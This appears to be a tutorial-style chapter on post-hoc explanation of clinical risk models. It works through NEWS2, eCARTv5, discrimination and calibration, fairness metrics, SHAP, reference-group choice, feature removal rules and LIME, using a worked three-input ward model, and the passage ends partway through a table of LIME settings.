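# Explaining clinical risk models after training: feature attribution, surrogate models and the case for using several methods

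## Clinical risk models and what it means to explain one

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that an individual patient will have a particular health outcome, such as moving from a ward to intensive care by the next day or returning to hospital within a month. Some of these models are short sums that a nurse can do on paper. Others come from machine learning, in which a computer fits the model to the records of past patients. These models can combine a hundred measurements in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model. Post-hoc explanation methods address this problem by leaving the trained model unchanged and producing a separate account of its behaviour, such as a list of the inputs that raised one patient's estimated risk.

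Many methods exist for explaining a clinical risk model after training, and two of them may explain the same patient's predicted risk differently. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) surveyed the field in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* and advised researchers to combine diverse methods to enhance trust and fairness. The advice sounds sensible, but assessing it requires knowing what the methods compute and what "trust" and "fairness" mean.

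### Risk models, simple and complex

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for studies of prediction models, separates diagnostic models from prognostic ones. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now. For example, ADNEX, the worked example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), estimates the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant rather than benign. A prognostic model estimates the probability that something will happen later, which is what people usually mean by risk prediction. In the data for a prognostic model, some patients are lost to follow-up before the outcome can occur, and staff treat the others in the meantime, so the records show risk already altered by care. Unlike a plain classifier, which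 outputs a category such as "ill" or "well", a risk model outputs a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which to act.

The most familiar example in British hospitals is NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians sets out in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Staff score six routine measurements (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature) from 0 to 3 according to how abnormal each one is, and add two points if the patient needs extra oxygen. A total of 5 triggers an urgent review and a total of 7 an emergency assessment. The College adds that the score does not replace clinical judgement and that a worried clinician should override it. NEWS2 produces a points total rather than a probability, so estimating risk from it requires data on how often patients with each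 total went on to deteriorate.

eCARTv5 does a similar job by very different means. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained it on 901,491 hospital admissions to predict death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. It has 97 inputs, including laboratory results, nursing notes and trends over time. The underlying method is gradient-boosted trees: the computer builds a long series of small decision trees, each one correcting the errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. Any one of the trees would be easy to read, but the sum of them is not, and Churpek and colleagues list this difficulty first among the limitations of their study.

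### How good is the model?

Two properties matter most, and a model can have either without the other. The first is discrimination, the ability to give higher risks to the patients who go on to have the outcome. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

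Calibration is how closely the estimated risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 20% will have the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues show that a model can be badly calibrated without any loss of AUROC. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC the same, because the ranking of patients would not change, but clinicians who relied on those probabilities would advise against extensive surgery for women who almost certainly have cancer.

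eCARTv5 discriminates well. Churpek and colleagues validated it externally on 1.77 million admissions to 21 hospitals that had supplied none of the training data, and found an AUROC of 0.834, against 0.766 for the original NEWS. The AUROC ranged from 0.807 to 0.872 across the three health systems, so the model's performance depends on where it is used. The team checked calibration on a later set of patients. Predicted risk was close to observed risk at low scores but too low at high scores.

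A more complex model is not always a better one. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six early warning scores on 362,926 admissions. eCARTv5 came first with 0.895 and NEWS2 second with 0.831. The Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary AI score from the company behind a widely used American record system, managed only 0.808, less than a sum that needs no computer. (The AUROCs are higher than in the other study partly because Edelson and colleagues sampled one reading per admission. Both papers have authors at AgileMD, the company that markets eCART, which is a reason for some caution about the size of its lead.)

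The threshold for action is a separate choice, and Van Calster and colleagues argue that it should rest on medical rather than statistical grounds. For ADNEX, doctors often use 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed.

### A ward model small enough to check

eCARTv5 has 97 inputs, so nobody can list its output for every combination of them. Even if every input were yes/no, the full table would have about 1.6 × 10²⁹ rows. The table for an invented model with three yes/no inputs has only eight rows, so a reader can check any explanation of that model against its full table.

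The inputs are low oxygen (O), fast breathing (R) and a long stay in hospital (L). Every patient starts at a risk of 5%. Low oxygen adds 5 percentage points, fast breathing adds 5, and a long stay adds 25. If low oxygen and fast breathing occur together, the model adds a further 30. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no:

risk (%) = 5 + 5·O + 5·R + 25·L + 30·O·R

| Inputs present | Sum | Risk | Alert at 40%? |
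|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5% | No |
| O | 5 + 5 | 10% | No |
| R | 5 + 5 | 10% | No |
| L | 5 + 25 | 30% | No |
| O and R | 5 + 5 + 5 + 30 | 45% | Yes |
| O and L | 5 + 5 + 25 | 35% | No |
| R and L | 5 + 5 + 25 | 35% | No |
| O, R and L | 5 + 5 + 5 + 25 + 30 | 70% | Yes |

The ward sends an alert when the predicted risk reaches 40%. This threshold means the ward will accept three false alarms for every two true ones, by the reasoning that Van Calster and colleagues apply to ADNEX. The patient whose prediction we will explain has all three inputs and a predicted risk of 70%.

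The last term of the formula, the extra 30 points, is an interaction, which is an effect that two inputs have only in combination. Without this term, each input would have its own fixed number of points, and the patient's predicted risk would be trivial to explain. The interaction makes it unclear how much of the 70% is due to low oxygen, even to someone who knows the whole formula.

### Kinds of explanation

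The ward model and NEWS2 are both interpretable models, which means each is simple enough for its own calculation to serve as the explanation. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, point out that such an explanation is correct by design, because it is the model. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, which can describe the model incorrectly.

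The usual reason for taking this risk is that simpler models sometimes predict less accurately. eCARTv5, a tree-based model, replaced eCARTv2, a logistic regression (in essence a weighted sum of the inputs), and the AUROC in the external hospitals rose from 0.775 to 0.834. But Churpek and colleagues also added trends and used more recent data, and they do not claim to know how much of the gain came from the trees. The comparison therefore does not show that a readable model with the same inputs would have predicted much worse.

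Explanations can also be global, describing the model's behaviour over all patients, or local, accounting for one prediction. Churpek and colleagues published a global explanation of eCARTv5 that ranks its inputs, with the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours first. A doctor learns little from this ranking about why a particular patient's score has just jumped, and Churpek and colleagues call for methods that would give clinicians that information. Markus and colleagues note that one can use a global explanation for a single patient, with some loss of accuracy. In the ward model, for example, low oxygen adds 5 points to the risk of a patient who is breathing normally and 35 points to the risk of one who is breathing fast. If half the patients breathe fast, the average effect is 20 points, which is 15 points too high or too low for every patient.

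Two standards for judging an explanation are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how correctly the explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility is how well it fits what clinicians already believe. Suppose someone says that low oxygen on its own is the ward model's strongest warning sign. Most doctors would find this plausible, but it is false, because low oxygen alone adds 5 points and a long stay alone adds 25. The faithful explanation, that a long stay alone adds five times as many points as low oxygen alone, might seem odd to the same doctors.

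A faithful explanation can be most useful when it looks odd. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from 2015 in which a model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of complications. The model had picked up the effect of the more aggressive care those patients received, not any protective effect of asthma. A faithful explanation of that model would look wrong to any doctor, so showing it to one could expose the fault. A method that left out the odd result would score better on plausibility but hide the fault.

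(Markus and colleagues use the word "fidelity" for what is here called faithfulness. Fidelity is more useful as the name of a narrower quantity, the closeness with which the predictions of a simple imitation match those of the model it imitates.)

### Who wants an explanation, and of what

Developers mostly want to find faults. They need to know whether the model depends on inputs it should not use, and a global explanation is often the place to start. Markus and colleagues accept this use but caution that, although an explanation can help a person notice a problem, it cannot guarantee that there is none.

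In the workshops and pilot study that *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes, clinicians found that local explanations, which cover the prediction for a single patient, helped them trust the model, particularly when the important inputs matched their clinical knowledge. This finding concerns how plausible the explanations seemed and leaves open whether they were faithful to the model. The asthma case suggests that agreement with a doctor's expectations is a poor test of faithfulness. The same clinicians found the charts confusing and slow to read in a busy setting, especially when several inputs acted together. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ Voice* also worried about how such tools would fit into clinical work and affect relations with patients.

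The regulators in the workshops wanted to know that clinicians could use the explanations safely and effectively. They had little interest in why the model had made a specific decision.

Mesinovic and colleagues say that patients need to be able to find out how a model uses their data and whether the result is correct. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives them some support. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, though lawyers disagree over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Doctors also have a stake, because they must justify a decision to the patient.

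These are different questions, and one method is unlikely to answer them all. Padmanabhan and colleagues use one set of tools to identify which variables matter overall, another to explain why a particular patient received a particular prediction, and a third to show how the predicted risk changes as one variable changes. They also caution that the explanations from all these tools describe associations that the model uses, which need not be causes of the illness.

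### Trust and fairness

The goal for a clinical tool is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Trust in the everyday sense of feeling confident is a poor goal, because confidence in a model that is wrong does harm. Clinicians often have reason to override a model. When Edelson and colleagues set eCARTv5 to a threshold that caught about half of all deteriorations, 17.3% of the readings above it were followed within 24 hours by death or transfer to intensive care, compared with 9.5% for NEWS at a similar sensitivity. By this measure, roughly five in six warnings from eCARTv5, the best of the six scores, were false alarms. Edelson and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment in which clinicians tended to follow an AI model even when it was biased. An explanation that only makes clinicians more willing to agree with a model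 would worsen this tendency.

Fairness, for a risk model, means comparable errors and calibration across groups of patients, such as those defined by sex, age or race, though the details are disputed. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 fairness measures in 42 papers. Only 19 of the measures were designed for health care, and some of the 63 are incompatible with each other. For example, if one group has more illness than another, even a perfect model will flag more of its members and so fail a test that requires equal alert rates. Matos and colleagues would prioritize a minimum acceptable performance for every group over strict equality.

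The eCARTv5 study is better than most on this point but still incomplete. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.814 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients to 0.862 for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, and it beat the simpler scores in every racial group. But the study compared the groups by AUROC, which does not measure calibration. A model could rank the patients within each group very well and still underestimate the risk for everyone in one of them.

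### Current practice

In *Clinical XAI*, a tutorial on explaining risk prediction, Mesinovic and Zhu (2026) reviewed 97 studies from 2019 to 2024 that covered health records, text, images and genetic data. For tabular health records, the most common approach was to apply SHAP, which gives each input a share of the prediction, to ensembles of decision trees. eCARTv5 is one such ensemble. Only a minority of the papers reported any validation involving clinicians. The papers were also inconsistent in reporting calibration, effects in subgroups and whether the people rating the explanations agreed with one another. Mesinovic and Zhu propose tiers of evaluation as a remedy.

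SHAP's popularity is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are faithful or that they help anyone at the bedside. Most papers that use these methods don't include clinicians' views on whether the explanations help. Faithfulness can be checked partly by arithmetic, and the ward model is small enough to work through by hand.

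## Feature attribution: dividing a prediction among its inputs

A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each input a number for its share of the prediction. Most methods divide the difference between the patient's predicted risk and that of a reference patient. The ward model predicts 70% for the patient with all three abnormal inputs and 5% for a patient with none, so there are 65 percentage points to divide.

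Two simple ways of dividing the 65 points among the inputs fail. The first gives each input the points it would add on its own to the 5% baseline. Low oxygen gets 5 points, fast breathing 5 and the long stay 25, which leaves 30 points unexplained. The second gives each input the points the prediction would lose without it. Low oxygen gets 35, because the risk would fall from 70% to 35%, fast breathing also gets 35, and the long stay gets 25. These shares add up to 95 points instead of 65, because low oxygen and fast breathing each get the full 30 points of their interaction.

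### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for players who have to share a payoff they earned together. In his solution, each player's share is the average change in the payoff when that player joins, taken over every possible order of joining. Explanation methods treat the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

To write this down, let N be the set of all n inputs and S any subset of them. The value of S, written v(S), is the risk that the model predicts when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the others have the reference patient's values. If the reference patient has no abnormal inputs, the value of the empty set is 5, v(O) is 10, v(O, R) is 45 and v(N) is 70, as in the ward model's table. The Shapley value of input i is

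φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change when i joins the inputs in S. The first is a weight, the fraction of all n! orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For low oxygen the sum has four terms:

| Inputs already present | Risk before | Risk after adding O | Rise | Weight | Rise × weight |
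|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 5 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| R | 10% | 45% | 35 | 1/6 | 5.83 |
| L | 30% | 35% | 5 | 1/6 | 0.83 |
| R and L | 35% | 70% | 35 | 1/3 | 11.67 |

The last column adds up to 20. Fast breathing gets 20 by the same arithmetic, and the long stay gets 25 because it adds 25 points whatever came before it. The three attributions total 65, which is 70 − 5.

Averaging over orderings may look arbitrary, but Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four axioms, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, restate for predictive models:

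- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: two inputs that play the same part get the same share.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the prediction gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two simpler models, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

The axioms alone determine the attributions for the ward patient. Linearity allows each term of the model's formula to be attributed separately. The term 25·L involves only the long stay, so the dummy and efficiency axioms give the long stay all 25 points. In the same way, low oxygen and fast breathing each get 5 points from their own terms. The term 30·O·R treats low oxygen and fast breathing alike, so symmetry gives each another 15. The totals are 20 for low oxygen, 20 for fast breathing and 25 for the long stay, as before. Any model with yes/no inputs can be written as a sum of products like these,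 so the axioms determine a single set of attributions for every such model.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought these ideas together in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They showed that six existing explanation methods all describe a prediction as a sum of contributions from inputs, and that within this class only Shapley values have three properties they thought desirable. The most important is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's share must not go down.

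The shares are still hard to interpret. A doctor might reasonably take low oxygen's 20 points to mean that the prediction would be 50% if the oxygen reading were normal, but it would be 35%. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the general objection that Shapley values suit models that add up separate effects but are hard to interpret for other models. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider of a SHAP explanation state what a doctor may conclude from it. They add that a doctor can learn about the prediction from the values only where interactions are weak.

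One remedy is to report interactions separately. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes SHAP interaction values, which form a grid with each input's own effect on the diagonal and the shared effects in the other cells. For the ward patient, the diagonal values are 5, 5 and 25, and the 30-point interaction is split into 15 in each of the two cells that pair low oxygen with fast breathing. This recovers the model's formula exactly. The drawback is the grid's size, since a model with 97 inputs has 4,656 pairs.

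### Choosing the reference group

Suppose the reference patient has also had a long stay but has normal oxygen and breathing. The model predicts 30% for that person, so the gap is now 40 points. Low oxygen and fast breathing still get 20 points each, but the long stay, previously the largest contributor, gets 0 because the two patients do not differ in it. Changing the reference patient has changed the attribution, even though the model and the patient being explained are the same.

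Most software compares the patient with a group rather than a single reference patient. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) show in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that each input's share is then the average of its shares against each member of the group. The table gives the ward patient's shares against four references. In the last one, all eight kinds of patient are equally common.

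| Reference | Reference risk | O | R | L | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abnormal inputs | 5% | 20 | 20 | 25 | 65 |
| Long stay only | 30% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Fast breathing only | 10% | 35 | 0 | 25 | 60 |
| Equal mix of all eight | 30% (average) | 13.75 | 13.75 | 12.5 | 40 |

The long stay ranks first when the comparison is a patient with no abnormal inputs, and last when it is the mixed group. The attribution for low oxygen ranges from 13.75 to 35. All four rows are correct and satisfy the axioms.

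The same thing happens with real patients. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a neural network on an American health survey to predict death within fifteen years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the general population, much of the prediction was attributed to his age and sex. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer contributed, age contributed less, and physical activity contributed much more because he was active for his age. Chen and colleagues recommend grouping patients by traits they cannot change, such as age and sex, and using the patient's own group as the reference. They also report that this choice did better in a test that replaced inputs with the average values for older men. That test measures how older men differ from one another, so it was likely to favour a reference group of older men.

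In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) sensibly conclude that an attribution explains why a model made one prediction rather than another, and that the user should choose the comparison first. A nurse deciding whom to see next might want to compare a patient with the others on the ward tonight. A doctor who wants to know why a score has just jumped needs a comparison with the same patient's readings from yesterday. A comparison with the average patient in the training data doesn't directly answer either question.

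The axioms don't determine this choice, because they apply only after v is defined. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless" for model explanation. That seems too strong, since the answer is still unique for any one definition of v, but it is a fair criticism of papers that cite the axioms without discussing the reference.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report such choices. *Beyond Binary Cutoffs*, a 2026 study of patients with suspected urinary stones, does state its reference group, a random sample of 100 patients, but its description of the calculation is more worrying. The researchers replaced each input in turn with values from the sample, kept the others at the patient's own values, and recorded the average change as that input's contribution. If that description is complete, they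 used only the last step of each ordering. On the ward model, with the healthy patient as reference, this procedure gives 35, 35 and 25, the shares that add up to 95 instead of 65. The study nevertheless states that its contributions add up to the gap, which with this procedure would be true only of a model without interactions.

### Estimating the values for a real model

The Shapley formula requires the value of every subset of inputs, which is manageable for the ward model's three inputs but not for eCARTv5's 97. The simplest approximation averages each input's contribution over a random sample of orderings. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead estimates the contributions with a weighted linear fit and needs fewer runs of the model for similar accuracy.

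Both approaches have sampling error. Merrick and Taly show how to put a confidence interval around each share, which a doctor could use to judge whether the first and second items on a list are really in that order. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces the variation to the random choice of subsets and reference patients, and to randomness in training the model. Drawing more orderings reduces only the error from the choice of subsets.

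TreeSHAP, developed by Lundberg and colleagues, avoids random sampling of subsets but works only for models made of decision trees. It can take the trees one by one because, by linearity, the shares for a sum of trees are the sums of the shares for each tree. A single tree tests only a few inputs on the path to any one leaf, so most differences between subsets don't affect its output. TreeSHAP sends all the subsets down the tree together, rather than separately, and tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that go each way at each fork. At the leaves, it turns these proportions into Shapley weights.

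For T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of D, and M inputs, the number of steps falls from the order of T·L·M·2ᴹ to T·L·D². One of the models that Lundberg and colleagues explained, which predicts deaths over twenty years, has 6,765 trees of depth 4 and 79 inputs. By these formulas, explaining one person's prediction takes about 1.7 million steps instead of 5 × 10³⁰. This speed is probably much of the reason clinical papers so often use SHAP with tree ensembles.

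An input's share can also depend on the units. Logistic regression and boosted trees usually add up their terms on the log-odds scale, where a risk p becomes the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and SHAP values are often on that scale too. The long stay accounts for 38% of the gap between the ward patient and the healthy patient when risk is measured in percentage points, and 42% when it is measured in log-odds.

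In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, a clinical study from 2026, the researchers held out each hospital in turn, used SHAP to explain predictions for up to 2,000 of its patients, and pooled the results. This is a good design because it shows how the model makes predictions for patients from an unfamiliar hospital. But they calculated the SHAP values before a separate final step that corrected the model's calibration, so the values divide up an intermediate score. If a doctor saw the corrected risk beside those values, the values would explain the uncorrected score instead of the risk shown.

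### What "removing" an input means

A risk model generally cannot run if an input such as blood pressure is missing. To "remove" an input, an explanation method therefore has to substitute other values for it, and there are two main rules for choosing them.

Marginal removal (also called interventional) replaces the removed input with values from the reference group, ignoring the patient's other inputs. Conditional removal (also called observational) replaces it with values that are likely given the inputs still present. The two rules agree when the inputs are independent, but vital signs depend on one another. For example, the ward dataset used in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) includes systolic pressure (the peak of each heartbeat), diastolic pressure (the trough) and mean arterial pressure, and the mean always lies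 between the other two.

Suppose a patient in shock has a systolic pressure of 80, a diastolic of 50 and a mean of 60, and a healthy reference patient has 120, 80 and 93. If marginal removal replaces the first patient's mean with the reference value but keeps the systolic pressure, the model has to predict the risk of someone with a systolic pressure of 80 and a mean of 93. This is impossible, because systolic pressure is the peak and an average can't exceed the peak. The training data contains no such patient, so the model's output could be almost anything, but it still goes into the Shapley sum.

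Conditional removal avoids impossible patients but can give credit to an input that the model never uses. For example, a model might predict a risk of 5%, add 20 points if the mean pressure is low, and ignore the systolic pressure. In the reference group, one patient in ten has both pressures low and the rest have neither, so the average predicted risk is 7%. A patient with both pressures low has a predicted risk of 25%, which leaves 18 points to divide. Marginal removal gives all 18 to the mean pressure. Under conditional removal, knowing that either pressure is low implies that the other is low too, so whichever is added first gets all 18 points. Averaged over the two orders, each pressure gets 9.

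Conditional removal can give shares to inputs that a model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 people with diabetes, and it used only three of the ten inputs. Conditional removal gave non-zero shares to the other seven. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted five-year mortality from age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model, but when they included it in the explanation, conditional removal gave it a share.

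Conditional removal is also harder to carry out, because it requires estimating how every set of inputs depends on every other. One could look up past patients who match on the known values, but Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if no other patient shares any exact value with the patient in question, the only match is that patient, and every input gets an equal share regardless of the model. Researchers therefore have to smooth the data or model the dependence. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries large pretrained models for this purpose.

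Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but, to make it computable, assumed that the inputs were independent, which amounts to marginal removal. By default, TreeSHAP instead follows both branches when a tree splits on a missing input, and weights them by how many training patients went each way. If 80 of 100 patients went left to a risk of 10% and 20 went right to a risk of 45%, the value is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 45%, or 17%. Merrick and Taly class this as conditional removal, but it accounts for the patient's other inputs only where the tree has already tested them. TreeSHAP also has an option that enforces independence. Two papers that report "SHAP values" may therefore have used different rules.

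Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the purpose, and they tested both rules on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they changed each applicant's inputs to average values in the order that the explanation ranked them, and predicted risk fell much faster with the rankings from marginal removal. This result is almost guaranteed, because changing an input that the model does not use cannot change its prediction. For the other task, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional removal found more of the 40 because it spread credit across genes that carry the same information. So although neither rule shows which inputs cause illness, marginal removal is better for checking what a risk model does, as long as one remembers that it can test the model on impossible patients, and conditional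 removal is better for exploring what the data contain.

Even with marginal removal, the split of credit between overlapping inputs can be an accident of training. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, warn that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between systolic and mean pressure. Two models can predict equally well while one relies on systolic pressure and the other on mean pressure, and faithful explanations of the two will differ. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* (2026) reports the same problem with body measurements such as waist size and body mass index. Many logistic regressions performed almost equally well but divided the credit differently. The researchers chose to explain a version that holds coefficients close to zero, because its shares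 were steadier. That choice is reasonable if doctors will use the same version.

### Gradients and shuffled columns

Some attribution methods for neural networks use the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. The plain gradient measures sensitivity. If the ward model's inputs could take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient at the patient's own values would be 35 for low oxygen, 35 for fast breathing and 25 for the long stay, and these would not add up to the gap.

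Integrated gradients corrects this by moving in a straight line from a reference patient x′ to the patient x and averaging the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient. In the ward model, the gradient for low oxygen is 5 + 30α, because low oxygen has a larger effect as breathing gets faster. The gradient averages 20 along the line, so low oxygen gets 20. Fast breathing also gets 20 and the long stay gets 25, which match the Shapley values. This agreement depends on the ward model's simple form, and the two methods differ for most neural networks. Integrated gradients also needs a reference, so it has the same problem as SHAP with the choice of comparison. It does not work on tree ensembles, as Sundararajan and Najmi note, because the output of these models, which include eCARTv5,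 changes in steps and has no useful gradient.

Deep Taylor decomposition works backwards from a neural network's output. At each neuron, it approximates the calculation by a simple sum (the first terms of a Taylor series) and divides the neuron's share of the output among the neurons that fed it, until all of the output has been assigned to the inputs. In the form that Brankovic and colleagues used, all the shares are positive, so the method can rank inputs by importance but cannot show, for example, that a normal oxygen level lowered the risk.

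It was also one of the first attribution methods used in acute care. Researchers had developed it for image classification, and Brankovic and colleagues recount that Lauritsen and colleagues applied it in 2020 to a neural network that predicted acute critical illness. Clinical researchers have since mostly preferred SHAP, which works on any kind of model and gives each input a positive or negative share of the prediction.

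Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each patient gets another patient's oxygen reading, for example, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The method needs no gradient, but it requires known outcomes, which SHAP does not, and it does not explain predictions for individual patients. An input that changes the predictions a lot without making them more accurate can have large SHAP values and a permutation importance near zero. Shuffling one blood pressure column while leaving the others unchanged also creates impossible combinations of readings, as marginal removal does.

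An input can score low and still be informative. If a model relies equally on two nearly identical measurements, shuffling one worsens the predictions only somewhat, because the other still carries much of the information. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) separates three questions that such rankings tend to mix together: how well an input predicts the outcome alone, how much it adds once all the other inputs are known, and how much it adds on average over all subsets. Two near-duplicates both score well on the first measure and close to zero on the second, while the third splits the credit between them.

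### From single patients to a global ranking

The usual way to make a global explanation from SHAP values is to average the absolute values for each input over all patients. Brankovic and colleagues did this for a gradient-boosted model that predicts a deterioration alert on adult wards within eight hours. Length of stay ranked first, followed by oxygen saturation, systolic pressure, the number of vital signs recorded and the lowest oxygen saturation. Developers would want to investigate this list, because how often staff record vital signs may reflect how worried they already are. Oxygen saturation appears twice, so the ranking understates its importance relative to inputs that enter the model once. Adding up the SHAP values of related inputs for each patient before averaging would fix that.

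An average also hides differences between patients. If all eight kinds of patient are equally common on the ward and together form the reference group, the average size of the SHAP value is 12.5 for the long stay and 10 each for low oxygen and fast breathing. The long stay therefore ranks first globally, but it ranks last for the patient with all three inputs, at 12.5 against 13.75 for each of the others. Permutation importance, measured by squared error and assuming that outcomes occur at the predicted rates, ranks all three inputs equally. This is because it gives more weight to large changes in the prediction, and low oxygen has a large effect when breathing is fast.

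Averaging an input's effects across patients obscures rare dangers most. An abnormal test result that adds 50 points to the risk of one patient in a hundred has the same average effect as an input that changes everyone's risk by half a point. In a mortality model that they trained on 14,407 Americans, Lundberg and colleagues found that many laboratory tests had little importance overall but a very large effect for a few people, nearly always towards a higher risk. They recommend plotting a dot for every patient instead of a single bar for each input, which also shows the direction of each effect and can reveal interactions. In their model, for example, a systolic pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

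Developers can also divide a model's error, instead of its prediction, among its inputs, which can reveal problems in the data. Lundberg and colleagues did this with a model that estimates how long hospital procedures will take. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The model's overall error did not reveal the change, but the error attributed to one of the rooms showed clearly when it began. The same check also revealed a real fault they had not known about, a temporary configuration problem in the record system that had affected the entries for general anaesthesia.

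## Surrogate models: imitating the risk model with a simpler one

Another way to explain a complex risk model is to build a simpler model, called a surrogate, that makes similar predictions, and interpret that instead. Researchers fit the surrogate to the complex model's predictions rather than to what happened to the patients, so a good surrogate also reproduces the complex model's mistakes. A global surrogate covers all patients, while a local surrogate covers only those who resemble the patient whose prediction needs explaining, because a simple model is more likely to match a complex one over a small range of cases.

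### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known local method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It needs only a model's predictions and not its inner workings, so it can explain any risk model. For one patient, it works in four steps:

1. Simulate several thousand patients by changing some of the real patient's inputs at random.
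2. Run the risk model on each simulated patient.
3. Give each simulated patient a weight, which is larger the more closely they resemble the real one.
4. Fit a short weighted sum of the inputs to the model's predictions, so that errors on the closest patients count most.

The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² + Ω(g), where πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

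Here x is the real patient, f is the risk model and the sum runs over the simulated patients z. The surrogate uses z′, a simplified version of z with a 1 for each input that matches the real patient and a 0 for each that does not. D measures the distance between two patients, and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity. In the original version, it rules out any surrogate with more than K inputs, and LIME uses the lasso, a form of regression that drives small coefficients to zero, to pick the K inputs.

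### Two neighbourhoods for the ward patient

The ward patient has low oxygen, fast breathing and a long stay, and the model predicts a risk of 70%. For patients who differ from this one in a single input, it predicts 35% without the low oxygen, 35% without the fast breathing and 45% without the long stay. A linear surrogate for just these four kinds of patient has coefficients of 35 for low oxygen, 35 for fast breathing and 25 for the long stay, with a constant of −25. It matches all four predictions exactly, and the long stay ranks last of the three inputs.

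If the surrogate has to fit all eight kinds of patient equally well, the coefficients become 20, 20 and 25, with a constant of −2.5, and the long stay ranks first. Each coefficient is the average risk of the four kinds of patient who have the input minus the average risk of the four who do not. For low oxygen, that is 40% minus 20%.

Both fits use the same model, patient and form of surrogate, so the top-ranked input differs only because the neighbourhood does. The narrow fit describes what would happen to this patient's prediction if one input were normal, while the wide fit describes what each input does on average across the ward. A doctor could reasonably want either, but a bar chart of LIME coefficients doesn't show which one was used.

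Real neighbourhoods usually lie between these two. Suppose each input on which a patient differs from the one being explained multiplies that patient's weight by w. The coefficients for low oxygen and fast breathing are then each 5 + 30/(1 + w), while the coefficient for the long stay remains 25. The long stay therefore ranks below the other two when w is less than 0.5 and above them when w is greater, and neither the patient nor the model determines which side of 0.5 to choose.

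### The settings a user must choose

LIME's standard software has defaults for these choices. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) works out mathematically what those defaults do for tables of numbers, the form most health records take.

| Setting | Usual default |
|---|---|
| How to simplify a continuous input | Four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training data |
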